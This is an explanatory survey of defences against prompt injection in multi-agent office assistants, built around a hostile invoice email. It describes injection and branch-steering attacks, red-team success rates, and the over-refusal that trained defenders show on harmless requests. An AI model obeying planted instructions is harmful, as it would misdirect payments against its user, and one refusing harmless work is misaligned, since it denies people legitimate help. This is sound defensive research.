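- Tagging with datamarking stopped all the attacks.
- Tagging with a standing instruction never to modify the user's instructions let 3 percent through.
- Tagging with the user's request repeated around each agent's message let 16 percent through.

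The receiving agents mostly obeyed the message even though it was correctly labelled. Lee and Tiwari don't find this surprising, since injections in emails also work on models that have just read a line identifying the text as an email. A source label shows who wrote something, but the model also has to know what that implies, and the second and third combinations each included a hint about this. The perfect score needs some caution because Lee and Tiwari wrote all their attacks by hand, and they warn that algorithmically generated attacks can get past such defences.

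### Training a model to act on the label

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to teach models which sources to prioritize. They argue that injections succeed because models give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. Their instruction hierarchy puts the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier output, and tool results last.

The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is "aligned", meaning that it shares the aims and limits of the higher-ranked ones. If the instruction is "misaligned", meaning that it opposes the higher-ranked ones or is unrelated to them, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue. The researchers taught this with two kinds of examples.

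To create training examples for aligned instructions, requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" were split into parts, which were placed at different levels of the hierarchy. The model was then trained to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. This teaches the model that an instruction isn't suspect just because it ranks low.

For misaligned instructions, the researchers recorded the model's answer to a task, inserted an attack into the material, and trained the model to give the same answer. To get realistic attacks on web searches, they trained a second model to write injections and rewarded it when the first model followed them. In the case of Maya's invoice, the correct answer would be what the assistant does with an ordinary invoice. The request for automatic payment would then be added, and the assistant would learn to pay the invoice once and do nothing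 else.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy that had similar training without them. Robustness rose by up to 63 percent on the main tests and by up to 34 percent on kinds of attack they had deliberately left out of training. The improvement on those unfamiliar attacks, which included injections through tools other than a web browser, suggests that the model had learned something about rank and not just a list of known attacks. Training also worked much better than describing the hierarchy in the system message of a model without this training. The trained model was somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks, mostly on two tests designed to provoke such mistakes.

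Wallace and colleagues' definition allows a model to follow an instruction on a web page if it serves the user's request, such as an instruction to click a link for the basketball score the user asked about, but in training they treated every instruction from a web page or tool as misaligned. They list this simplification among the things to refine. An assistant that pays invoices would need that refinement more than one that looks up scores.

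OpenAI has since added a level. According to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), its models now learn the order system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, the paper behind that announcement, define the order exactly. Let B(0) be every response the model could give, and let C(i) be the responses that satisfy source number i, counting from the most trusted. Then

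B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i) if the two sets overlap, and B(i) = B(i−1) if they don't.

The model considers sources in order of trust, and each source can only narrow the options that more trusted ones have left open. If an instruction would leave no options, the model ignores it.

Guo and colleagues found that training on such conflicts can easily teach the wrong lesson. A model may fail because the task is hard, and training then penalizes it as if it had obeyed the wrong source. If a second model grades the answers, the first learns to exploit its mistakes. A model can also score well by refusing everything. The researchers therefore used very simple tasks, such as answering in a fixed format or keeping a number secret, and had a short program check each answer. They also added harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, and counted refusals of these as failures. During training, an attacker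 model kept testing and revising its messages against the current version of the model being trained.

After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Its score rose from 44 to 100 percent on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, but only from 88 to 91 percent on CyberSecEval 2, a published benchmark. The internal set is fixed, so a perfect score mainly shows that it has become too easy for this model. Users' preference scores fell from 0.46 to 0.40, and the model's answers beat those of OpenAI's older o1 in 66 percent of conversations, down from 71 percent. Without the harmless requests, the model would have become a little more robust and considerably less helpful.

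Four levels may not be enough for an office like Maya's. Her agents deal with the company, Maya, each other, known suppliers and strangers, and she would not trust any two of them equally. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models on conflicts among many ranked sources. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7 percent right, and GPT-5.4 got 39.4 percent. OpenAI had reported more than 99 percent for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. Human checks suggested that at least about 80 percent was attainable on the many-level test, so flaws in the benchmark don't explain the gap. The models tested now have successors, but they came from companies that already trained for hierarchy, so skill with a few fixed levels doesn't seem to extend automatically to many.

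One response is to train on more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and penalises more serious violations more heavily. A model would be penalised more for letting a tool result override the platform's safety rules than for a smaller violation lower in the hierarchy. Maya might want similar weighting, since ignoring her preferred report format matters less than setting up a standing payment to a stranger.

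### Marks inside the model

An attacker can write text that looks like text marks or role markers. Some researchers avoid this weakness by putting the source label in the numbers the model computes with. Before a model processes a token, it converts the token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. The word "pay" normally starts with the same embedding whether Maya or a stranger wrote it.

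*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) changes that by giving each of four levels of the hierarchy a list of numbers of its own. The software adds this list to the embedding of every token from that level:

final embedding = token embedding + level embedding

During fine-tuning, the model learns the level embeddings and how to respond to them. As with datamarking, the label runs throughout the text, but the software sets it according to the channel the text came through, and nothing the stranger types can change it. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds a second set of learned numbers, so the adjustment can vary between tokens in a passage.

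*ASIDE* (2025) uses only two categories, instructions and data, and adds no trainable parameters. It rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees and leaves instruction tokens unchanged. In two dimensions, this rotation would turn (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The rotation preserves an embedding's length and information but changes its direction, so the model can tell data from instructions from its first layer onward. In tests on several versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, the rotation separated instructions from data better than segment embeddings did. It also lowered the success rates of direct and indirect injection attacks without any safety training, and the models remained as useful as before.

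That last result is good evidence for the developers' view, because the models had seen no examples of attacks to memorise. But the tests covered only single exchanges, where instructions are clearly distinct from data. Messages between agents are often both, like the planning agent's order to pay an account whose number came from a stranger's email. These methods also require access to the model's internals, so Maya's company couldn't add them to a model it rents.

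### The rules the developers have written down

Before a model can be trained to rank its sources, somebody has to choose the ranking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, assigns instructions to levels of authority. Models should honour a user's request unless it conflicts with instructions from the developer or from OpenAI's platform. Guidelines rank below the user's instructions, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing.

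*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version of the document, quotes its rule that models must by default treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs "as information rather than instructions to follow". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes much the same position in the second version, where untrusted data ranks below the guidelines and is ignored by default. It also reports that when instructions at the same level conflict, an explicit instruction takes priority over an implicit one, and after that a later instruction takes priority over an earlier one.

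Under the Model Spec, OpenAI also expects an agent to fill in details that its instructions leave out, while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. This permits agent-derived intents, within limits that the model has to judge. OpenAI tests whether models follow the document with short conversations, each about a single clause. In one, the developer has told a chatbot to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The model passes only if it answers with one haiku. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update of 18 August 2026 mostly concerned teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance, so the order of authority appears unchanged.

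Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats documents and tool results similarly. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but should not obey them as if they came from a principal. Under the constitution, an agent that directs other agents counts as their operator or user, so they should follow its instructions. What they send back counts as information.

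### The ranking applied to Maya's invoice

The mail-reading agent has the easiest job. It receives the email as a tool result, so under either company's rules it should treat the request for automatic payment as information rather than an instruction. A well-trained agent would report that the sender asks for future payments to be automatic, but would not recommend this or add it to a task list.

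The effect on the planning agent depends on how the software presents that report. Under Anthropic's rule, the report is also just information. In Wallace and colleagues' original order, a model's output ranks one step above a tool result, so the stranger's request could gain a little authority because an agent repeated it. If the developer carelessly passes the report along as a user message, the request gets the same rank as Maya's instruction. It would also arrive after hers, and the later of two explicit instructions at the same level takes precedence.

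The payment agent is in the worst position because it is supposed to obey the planning agent. If the planning agent has adopted the planted goal, the payment agent will set up the monthly transfer even if it ranks its sources perfectly. It could resist only if the order still carried a label tracing it to the stranger.

Guo and colleagues' formula has a gap here as well. Under it, the model should drop a low-ranked instruction when it can't be reconciled with the higher ones. But an assistant can pay this week's invoices and also set up a monthly transfer, so by the formula alone it should do both, unless it reads "this week's" as a limit. Wallace and colleagues' definition closes the gap by treating an instruction unrelated to the user's request as misaligned. The rule that tool results carry no authority closes it too. For planted goals, then, denying authority to outsiders matters more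 than how the sources above them are ranked.

None of this helps with the changed account number, which isn't an instruction. A careful model might notice the change and ask Maya about it, but that would come from its general good sense about invoices.

### A probability and no guarantee

Critics object that a model trained to rank its sources will usually, but not always, rank them correctly. Unlike a conventional payment program, it can mistake a stranger's text for a command, and an attacker can search for wording that causes this mistake.

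OpenAI's own tests support the objection. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack three versions of GPT-5-Mini and refine their attacks as they went. Successful attackers shared a bounty, usually $510 for each pairing of model and task type.

| Version attacked | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded (%) | Attempts that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2 | 1.5 |
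| After hierarchy training | 52 | 11.7 | 0.4 |
| After training, with a second model checking answers | 43 | 7.1 | 0.2 |

Training cut the success rate by two thirds, even though the attackers tried harder. But the last two columns show how much the result depends on the number of attempts. Even with a failure rate of 0.4 percent, attackers who could keep trying succeeded on more than one task in nine. An attacker could keep trying against Maya's company too, because sending it fifty invoices costs almost nothing.

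The rates don't transfer directly to Maya's office. The tests reused the simple tasks from training, such as keeping a number secret, which probably favoured the trained model. But the attackers could refine their messages over dozens of attempts, while a stranger who emails Maya's company may learn only whether the money arrives. This limited feedback protects her less if the company uses a widely sold assistant, because the stranger can buy the same one and practise on it.

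Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker model against the finished defender, after they had stopped updating the defender. The attacker's success rate started low and rose as its training continued.

Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks, and left open whether models could become robust enough for high-stakes work. The developers claim only that training lowers the risk and that other safeguards should catch part of what remains. Guo and colleagues' results give this some support, since the checking model lowered human attackers' success rate from 11.7 to 7.1 percent and slowed the attacker model considerably. Guo and colleagues also suggest training attacker and defender together, so that the defender keeps facing new attacks.

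Extra safeguards don't always help. Several that made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust did little for the trained version on fixed sets of attacks, and some made it less robust and less capable. The checker in these tests was also the same model it was checking, so wording that fooled one had some chance of fooling the other. Wallace and colleagues mention another kind of safeguard, in which the software asks the user to approve certain actions. If Maya had to confirm every new standing payment, she could stop the transfer even after all three agents had accepted the stranger's goal.

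## The case for enforcing source labels in code outside the model

A rule that Maya must confirm every new standing payment is effective because ordinary code enforces it. The code checks only which function the agent has called, so it would hold the transfer however convincing the stranger's email was. Some security researchers want source labels to work the same way, because they think a label protects Maya only if ordinary software carries and enforces it. The email may still mislead the language model, but the model can't remove the label or do what the label forbids.

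### Labels from military computing

The method, information-flow control, comes from efforts to protect government secrets. In 1976 most systems could control who opened a file but not where its contents went afterwards. Denning proposed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* that every file, variable and user have a security class, with fixed rules about which classes may pass information to which others. When a program computes something from several values, the result gets a class at least as restrictive as that of each value, so a report based on one secret file and one public file is secret.

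Maya has the opposite problem, because she needs to keep bad information out. Security specialists call this integrity. K. J. Biba's 1977 MITRE report for the US Air Force, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, applied labels to it. The report compares indirect sabotage to poison hidden in food. The victim eats it willingly, much as Maya's agent opens the stranger's email.

For integrity, a result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input:

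label(f(x, y)) = min(label(x), label(y))

Suppose trusted data is labelled 1 and untrusted data 0. If the agent converts the untrusted invoice's 4,200 euros into dollars at the company's own trusted exchange rate, the result is labelled min(0, 1) = 0. The rule ignores what the function f does with its inputs. This is crude for ordinary programs but suits language models, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a text influenced a model's answer.

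The rule can also stop a program from doing its work. One of MITRE's policies, the low-water mark, applies it to the running program. When a program reads something less trusted than itself, it drops to that level and can then change only things at or below it. If Maya's planning agent opened one email from a stranger under this policy, it could no longer order any payment. MITRE's report calls this "rather disagreeable", because a program can lose access to what it needs and only a restart restores its level. Another MITRE policy, strict integrity, stops the program from reading less trusted items at all. The planning agent would keep its level but couldn't read the invoices.

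### Raising a label on purpose

The usual solution is endorsement, which means deliberately raising a label to a more trusted level. Maya endorses an account number if she checks it and tells the software to trust it. Ordinary code can also endorse the number after finding it in the company's records.

An attacker must not be able to influence the company's decision to endorse an account number. If the company endorsed any number that came with a statement that the supplier had verified it, the attacker would only need to add that statement. Letting a model decide after it has read the attacker's email would be little better, because the email may have influenced its decision. The decision has to rest on something the attacker can't write to, such as the company's own records.

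### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the planning model away from outside text, so its label never falls. It combines two older ideas, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on it. Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models protects the choice of steps, and tags called capabilities protect the data. Maya's request would go through four stages:

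1. A planning model reads the request and nothing else. It writes the whole plan as a short program before any software opens an email.
2. Where the program needs something from an email, a second, quarantined model reads it. This model can't call tools or change the program, and it returns its answer as structured data.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and which earlier values it depends on.
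4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares those records with a security policy and blocks the call if they don't satisfy it.

The planning model closely follows MITRE's strict integrity policy because it never reads anything less trusted than Maya's request. The quarantined model can read everything but can't act on any of it.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity means that only the planner determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions, and dividing the models is enough to provide it. Data-flow security means that outside text can't manipulate the values in those calls, and it depends on the policies in the fourth stage.

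### How FIDES hides what the planner doesn't need

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, in which the planning model chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan in advance. The software keeps a running label for everything the model has read. When a tool returns data with a lower label, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing the contents.

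Some of the planner's decisions depend on what a variable contains. The planner can open the variable, which lowers the label on its later decisions, as in MITRE's low-water mark policy, or it can send a question about the contents to a quarantined model that returns an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. Suppose Maya wants the agent to add a meeting to her calendar if someone requests one by email. The quarantined model returns yes, the planner decides to create an event, and a second query puts the date and participants into a variable for the calendar tool.

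FIDES includes the form of an answer in the answer's label. A yes or no carries one bit of information, too little to hold a planted instruction, while free text could hold a new goal. A company can therefore let the planner act on an untrusted yes or no but not on untrusted free text. This is a limited form of endorsement, which the company decides on before any email arrives.

The software checks each tool call before running it. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

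- An action with real consequences goes ahead only if the decision to take it, and the values it uses, come from trusted sources.
- Information goes only to people who have permission to read it.

A company can relax the first rule for particular values. It might require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in the body, so the agent can send a colleague a summary of a web page.

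### The labels on Maya's invoice

Suppose a single agent that works like CaMeL handles the whole job. Its planning model turns the request "Pay this week's supplier invoices" into a program that finds the invoices, extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the account number from each, and makes the payments. The labels are as follows.

| Item | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to make payments | Maya's request, through the plan | Trusted |
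| Text of the email | An outside sender | Untrusted |
| Name, amount and account number | The plan's question and the email | min(trusted, untrusted) = untrusted |
| Request for automatic payment | The email | Untrusted |

The request for automatic payment has no effect. Even if it influences the quarantined model, that model can return only the three values the program needs. The program has no step for setting up a standing payment, and the planning model has already finished. With FIDES, if the planner opened the email and then tried to set up the transfer, the software would find an untrusted label on that decision and block the call under its policy.

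The policies Costa and colleagues used in their tests checked the decision to act but not the values in the call. Under such a policy, the agent would accept the changed account number and send 4,200 euros to the stranger, because the decision to pay came from Maya. A stricter policy would also require a trusted account number, but that would block every honest payment along with this one, since all invoices come from outside the company.

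A list of known payees removes most of the false alarms. Ordinary code checks whether the invoice's account number is on the list and, if so, endorses it. FIDES could get a similar result by making the quarantined model choose a payee from the list. With 32 suppliers, the email could then affect only five bits of the payment order, which is enough to select the wrong supplier but not to introduce a new account.

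The stranger must not be able to change the list. If the agent updates supplier records from incoming mail, the stranger can add an account to the list one week and send an invoice the next. The invoice amount is also untrusted, so the program should compare it with the purchase order. Otherwise a supplier already on the list could charge too much, or a prankster could make Maya's company pay a real supplier for goods it never ordered.

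The list can't help when an honest supplier is new or has really changed banks, so the software has to ask Maya. It should show her the old and new account numbers and where the new one came from. She can then ring the supplier, using a phone number from the company's records and not the one in the email.

The table compares these arrangements. Each column after the first adds a measure to the one before it.

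| Case | Policy checks only the decision to act | Account number must also be trusted | Code endorses known payees | Software asks Maya about the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for automatic payment | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Known supplier, usual account | Paid | Blocked | Paid | Paid |
| Known supplier, changed account number | Paid | Blocked | Blocked | Maya decides |
| New, honest supplier | Paid | Blocked | Blocked | Maya decides |

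The last column assumes that Maya endorses only the account number. If she endorsed the whole email, the request for automatic payment would become trusted too.

### Attacks, utility and cost on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared it with an ordinary agent, which reads every tool result directly, and ran both with and without policy checks. The utility figures in the table come from trials without an attack.

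| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace utility (%) | Travel utility (%) | Banking utility (%) | Slack utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks stopped all the attacks, even on the ordinary agent. Hiding data in variables mainly improved utility, because the checks then blocked fewer legitimate actions. Travel was an exception because most of its tools could run after the agent had read untrusted text, so the ordinary agent lost no utility, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly.

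The zeros mean that no attack broke the policies. AgentDojo scored three injections against FIDES with checks as successful, but Costa and colleagues removed them after reading the transcripts. They did not count as successes any actions that the software had blocked or the policy allowed, or attacks that changed only the wording of an answer. They had also marked as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, which a company can't do as reliably when it has to guess where attacks will come from.

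In banking, the suite closest to Maya's work, FIDES with checks completed 52.5 percent of tasks, compared with 98.8 percent for the unprotected agent. Many of the failures were intentional, because the tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, and the policy forbids consequential actions after the agent reads the file. Others happened because GPT-4o made mistakes, such as confusing variable names. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised FIDES's travel score from 41 to 68 percent. Newer models would probably complete more tasks, but not the ones the policy is meant to block.

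Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion by up to 30 percent. But they think it is unfair to compare these systems with an unprotected agent acting alone, because a cautious company would have someone approve each payment that agent made. Labels let the software skip approval whenever an action satisfies the policy, so Kolluri and colleagues also measured how much an agent could do without asking.

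Agents with labels completed more tasks without human approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3 percent of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone. Adding labels and policy checks raised this to 35.5 percent, and FIDES reached 50.1 percent. PRUDENTIA, Kolluri and colleagues' successor to FIDES, reached 59.1 percent. It gives the planner the labels and policies, so that the planner can look for a way to complete the task without approval.

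PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a variable before the planner opens it. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, and the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2 against 75.7 percent) but needed about half as many human decisions.

Maya is also more likely to read each question if there are fewer of them. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who see too many approval requests start granting them without looking. They didn't measure this in their experiments, which had no human participants. Instead, they assumed that a person would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. They also leave open how to design a question that an attacker can't make misleading.

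The overhead depends on the design. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that existing methods slow agents down substantially. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL and FIDES to operate a computer and compared their token use with that of an unprotected agent. CaMeL's design used 1.88 times as many tokens. FIDES's used 29.6 times as many because it sends the growing history back to the planner at every step. The difference should be smaller on AgentDojo, where tasks are much shorter.

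### Labels among several agents

Maya's assistant consists of three agents, so the labels also have to stay attached when one agent passes data to another. If the planning agent passed on the account number as part of an ordinary instruction, the payment agent would treat it as a trusted value. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL's interpreter to prevent this. The extended interpreter protects the channel that carries instructions and sends values separately, with a record of their origin attached. The payment agent would receive the order to pay as an instruction and the account number as a value from an outside email. The tests used only a trivial policy, so they don't show how well stricter policies work across several agents.

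Untrusted labels also spread as agents exchange information. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied this spread, known as label creep, by simulating thousands of random tasks without language models. The tasks were made up of tool calls, some of which introduced a restrictive label. Any agent that received labelled information kept the label for the rest of the task, and the study measured the share of calls that carried it. The labels marked sensitive information, but untrusted labels would spread in the same way.

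Direct connections between agents kept the labels from spreading unnecessarily. A coordinator in the middle spread them further, because it picked up labels from messages it was only passing on. When four of a task's 20 calls were sensitive, the share of calls that got the label was about 5 percentage points higher with a coordinator than in an ideal network for the same task. Maya's planning agent also sits in the middle. Her company could let the mail-reading agent send account numbers directly to the payment agent, so that the planning agent doesn't pick up their label.

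Using more agents also slowed the spread, but if every agent can talk to every other, the number of connections to monitor grows with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. No arrangement stopped label creep completely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need safe ways to relax labels. The simulation counted labelled calls rather than failed tasks, so Maya can't use it to estimate how many invoices would get stuck.

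### What the software guarantees

If the labels and policies are correct, the software allows only tool calls that comply with the policies, however the attack is worded. Training a model to rank its sources can't guarantee this. CaMeL's division of labour also guarantees, even without policies, that outside text can't add a step to the plan.

Both guarantees assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. A goal planted in a tool's description would reach the planner with a trusted label, so Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude that attack. The software also can't correct the planning model when it misreads a request. If the model takes "this week's invoices" to include quotations, its plan will be wrong but still labelled as trusted throughout. The guarantees also depend on the labels being accurate, and an attacker may be able to forge them, or they may be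 lost as data moves through the system.

An attacker can also put false content in the agent's answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. If Maya asks which invoices are still unpaid, the stranger's email could make the model omit one, or tell her that the supplier has confirmed its new account. FIDES doesn't block replies to the user because it classes them as harmless. If Maya then makes the payment herself, the attacker has succeeded without making the agent break any rule. Showing her the label next to the answer would help only if she knows what it means.

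Labels may also miss what an outsider can infer from an agent's behaviour. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Suppose a program sets b to zero only if a is zero. Someone who looks at b afterwards can learn something about a, although the program never copied a into b. Similarly, if Maya's agent writes to a supplier only when the company is short of cash, the supplier can infer the shortage from receiving a message. FIDES tracks direct transfers of data but not these inferences. Costa and colleagues consider full protection impractical, because it would bar an agent that had read anything confidential from almost every action an outsider might notice.

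*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that would enforce labels even if an attacker had taken over the agent completely. Before starting, each agent would submit a list of what it may read, where it may send results and which sources may supply each output. The system would give the agent no way to do anything else, and could require a person to confirm money transfers. Someone trustworthy would still have to approve the list, which would have to be narrow enough to exclude the stranger's standing payment.

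### The objection that plans must adapt

Critics of this approach point out that much office work depends on what the agent reads. If an invoice doesn't match its purchase order, Maya's assistant should find out why, and the right next step may depend on an email it hasn't opened. A plan written in advance can't include every possibility. Costa and colleagues' own analysis supports the objection. In 44 percent of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the right sequence of steps depends on the data, compared with 5 percent of the workspace tasks.

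Defenders reply that a plan can include branches. Maya's program might have the agent pay the invoice if the amount matches the order and send it to her otherwise. The stranger's email can influence which branch runs, but it can't add a new one.

Foerster and colleagues tried this on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. This case is difficult because such an agent normally studies the screen before each action, which is not possible when planning is separated from reading. In their system, CaMeL-NOVA, the planner writes out many possibilities in advance. At each point, the quarantined model describes the screen, a second check answers a yes-or-no question such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo.

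The results were better than the objection would suggest, though the headline figures make them look better than they were. The tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected agent completed 57 percent of 109 tasks when allowed up to five attempts at each, but only 28 percent on the first attempt. These tasks appear to be the ones the same model had completed without protection. With the small model UI-TARS, the protected agent solved 29 percent of all tasks, against 24.4 percent for the unprotected agent. But the protected agent's score counted the best of three attempts and included 30 tasks that the benchmark scores as successes by default. On the first attempt, its score would have been about 22 percent.

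Repeating attempts is a reasonable way to compare plans in a laboratory, where a program can check the outcome. It helps Maya less, because her company can't pay the same invoice five times and keep the best result.

The branches also give attackers a new target. In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues put fake cookie banners inside advertisements, and their agent clicked on them because its plan included a legitimate step for closing cookie banners. Two extra checks, one of which used other models to confirm what was on the screen, did not reliably stop the attack. Data policies would not have helped much either, since a click has no fixed meaning. Maya's company can write a policy for its payment tool because that tool's action is fixed. The company can also plan each branch so that a false answer leads to a delay or a question instead of a payment.

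PRUDENTIA answers the objection another way, by letting the planner read what it needs and ask for endorsement when the next action requires it. On WASP's simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, it blocked every attack without asking the user anything, while attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of trials. But WASP has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to read untrusted text. The results therefore show that labels needn't interfere with simple work, but they provide little evidence about tasks in which the agent must adapt its plan to what it reads.

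A mismatched invoice would be a better test. The planner could ask the quarantined model to choose from a short list of reasons, such as a price change, a missing delivery or a duplicate, with a branch of the plan for each. If the email gave a reason not on the list, the agent would have to open it and check with Maya before taking any consequential action. Foerster and colleagues accept that the method is fundamentally limited when the untrusted document itself specifies the steps to take, because no planner can write those steps before somebody has read the document.

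## The case for recording and signing each intent with its origin

An agent that has to read a document before it can plan will take some of its goals from that document. One group of designs allows this and has the software record every goal the agent forms, along with who originated it, what it came from and what limits apply to it. The labels in CaMeL and FIDES can show that an account number came from an outside email. An intent record can show where a goal such as "pay this sender automatically from now on" came from, and it stays with the goal when one agent hands it to another.

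### Three records for one invoice

Suppose the 4,200 euro invoice in the stranger's email is number 17. Maya's assistant might hold the three records below. The layout is an example, and no standard prescribes it.

| | I0 | I1 | I2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pay this week's supplier invoices | Pay invoice 17 | Pay this sender automatically from now on |
| Kind | Explicit | Agent-derived | Agent-derived |
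| Originator | Maya | Planning agent | Planning agent |
| Derived from | Nothing earlier | I0, with the amount and account number from an outside email | An outside email, with no support in I0 |
| Limits | Supplier invoices, this week only | One payment of 4,200 euros | No maximum amount and no end date |
| Status | Active | May run after the check | Held |

The three-part defence then becomes a procedure that software can apply to the records:

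1. Every agent-derived intent needs a complete record, including its origin, before an agent can pass it on or act on it.
2. If an agent-derived intent conflicts with an explicit one, the explicit one prevails.
3. An agent-derived intent can't run until it passes an alignment check, which compares it with the explicit request, or until the user confirms it.

The first rule works only if the software fills in the origin, because a model that has read the stranger's email might enter "Maya" as the origin. A cautious origin field covers every outside source the model had read, like the running label in FIDES. The rule also helps against attacks on memory. If the stranger's request is saved as a note about Maya's preferences, the assistant will find the note next month but no record that the goal came from Maya.

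Under the second rule, I0 takes precedence over I2 because the record makes "this week" a limit on the whole task, and I2 has no time limit. The record also makes some altered goals detectable. If the planning agent stretched "this week's invoices" to cover the whole year, ordinary code could compare the dates in the derived record with those in I0 and reject the derived record.

I1 passes the third rule because paying one of this week's invoices is part of what Maya asked for. I2 fails and stays on hold. If Maya decides she does want automatic payments, the software should create a new record, I3, with her as its originator and her own maximum amount and end date. I2 keeps its original mark, so anyone reading the records later can see that the idea came from an email.

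### What a signature adds

If all of Maya's agents run on one well-protected server, an ordinary database can hold these records. Signatures become useful when a record passes through an agent or a company that might change it. To sign a record, software first computes its hash, a short string that changes if any part of the record changes. It then combines the hash with a secret key:

signature = Sign(secret key, hash(record))

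Anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed the record and whether the record has changed since. If the signed record I1 contains the hash of I0, nobody can later attach I1 to a different request. An agent would need Maya's secret key to present I2 as her own goal.

The strongest argument for signing is that it would let the bank tell whose wishes the payment agent is carrying out, which it can't do now. With I0 and I1 attached, the bank could see that Maya's request covers a single payment but not a standing transfer, and it wouldn't have to trust any of her agents.

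The bank and every other recipient have to check the signature. At least one agent in the Hugging Face attack failed to do this, so ordinary code in the payment tool, rather than an agent, should do the checking.

### Threats between the request and the payment

The most direct published treatment of these hand-offs is *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft by four researchers at Huawei. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Version 03 lists seven threats, three of which closely fit Maya's office.

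The first is substitution, in which a compromised planning agent changes the instruction it passes on, for example by raising an amount from 4,200 euros to 42,000. Encrypting the connections between agents doesn't prevent this. The planning agent is at one end of each connection and reads everything unencrypted, so the protection has to be part of the instruction itself.

Limits can also disappear over several hand-offs. Some agent frameworks can pass on only the previous agent's reply instead of the whole conversation, so a limit such as "this week" may be lost without an attack. Jiang and colleagues propose attaching the original limits to the instruction. An agent that rewrites the instruction could then narrow those limits but never widen them.

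The third threat is a false origin, where another program on Maya's laptop submits a request that appears to come from her. Her laptop is the best place to catch this, because software there can still check which program made the request and whether she was present. A server further along can't reconstruct those facts, so the laptop has to send a verified statement of them with the request.

Jiang and colleagues recommend checking at several points, with a final check by the system that carries out the action. They also warn that in some systems the agent decides when to ask for human approval. A deceived agent could fail to ask, so Maya's payment tool should itself block I2 unless she confirms it.

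The June 2026 document is an Internet-Draft, not a standard, and it expires on 24 December 2026. The IETF's page for the previous version, *Security Considerations for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* (2026), lists that version as an individual draft with no standards status. The current draft lists requirements but leaves message formats to other documents, and it gives no evidence that a system meeting those requirements would stop attacks.

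### Certificates with limits and an expiry time

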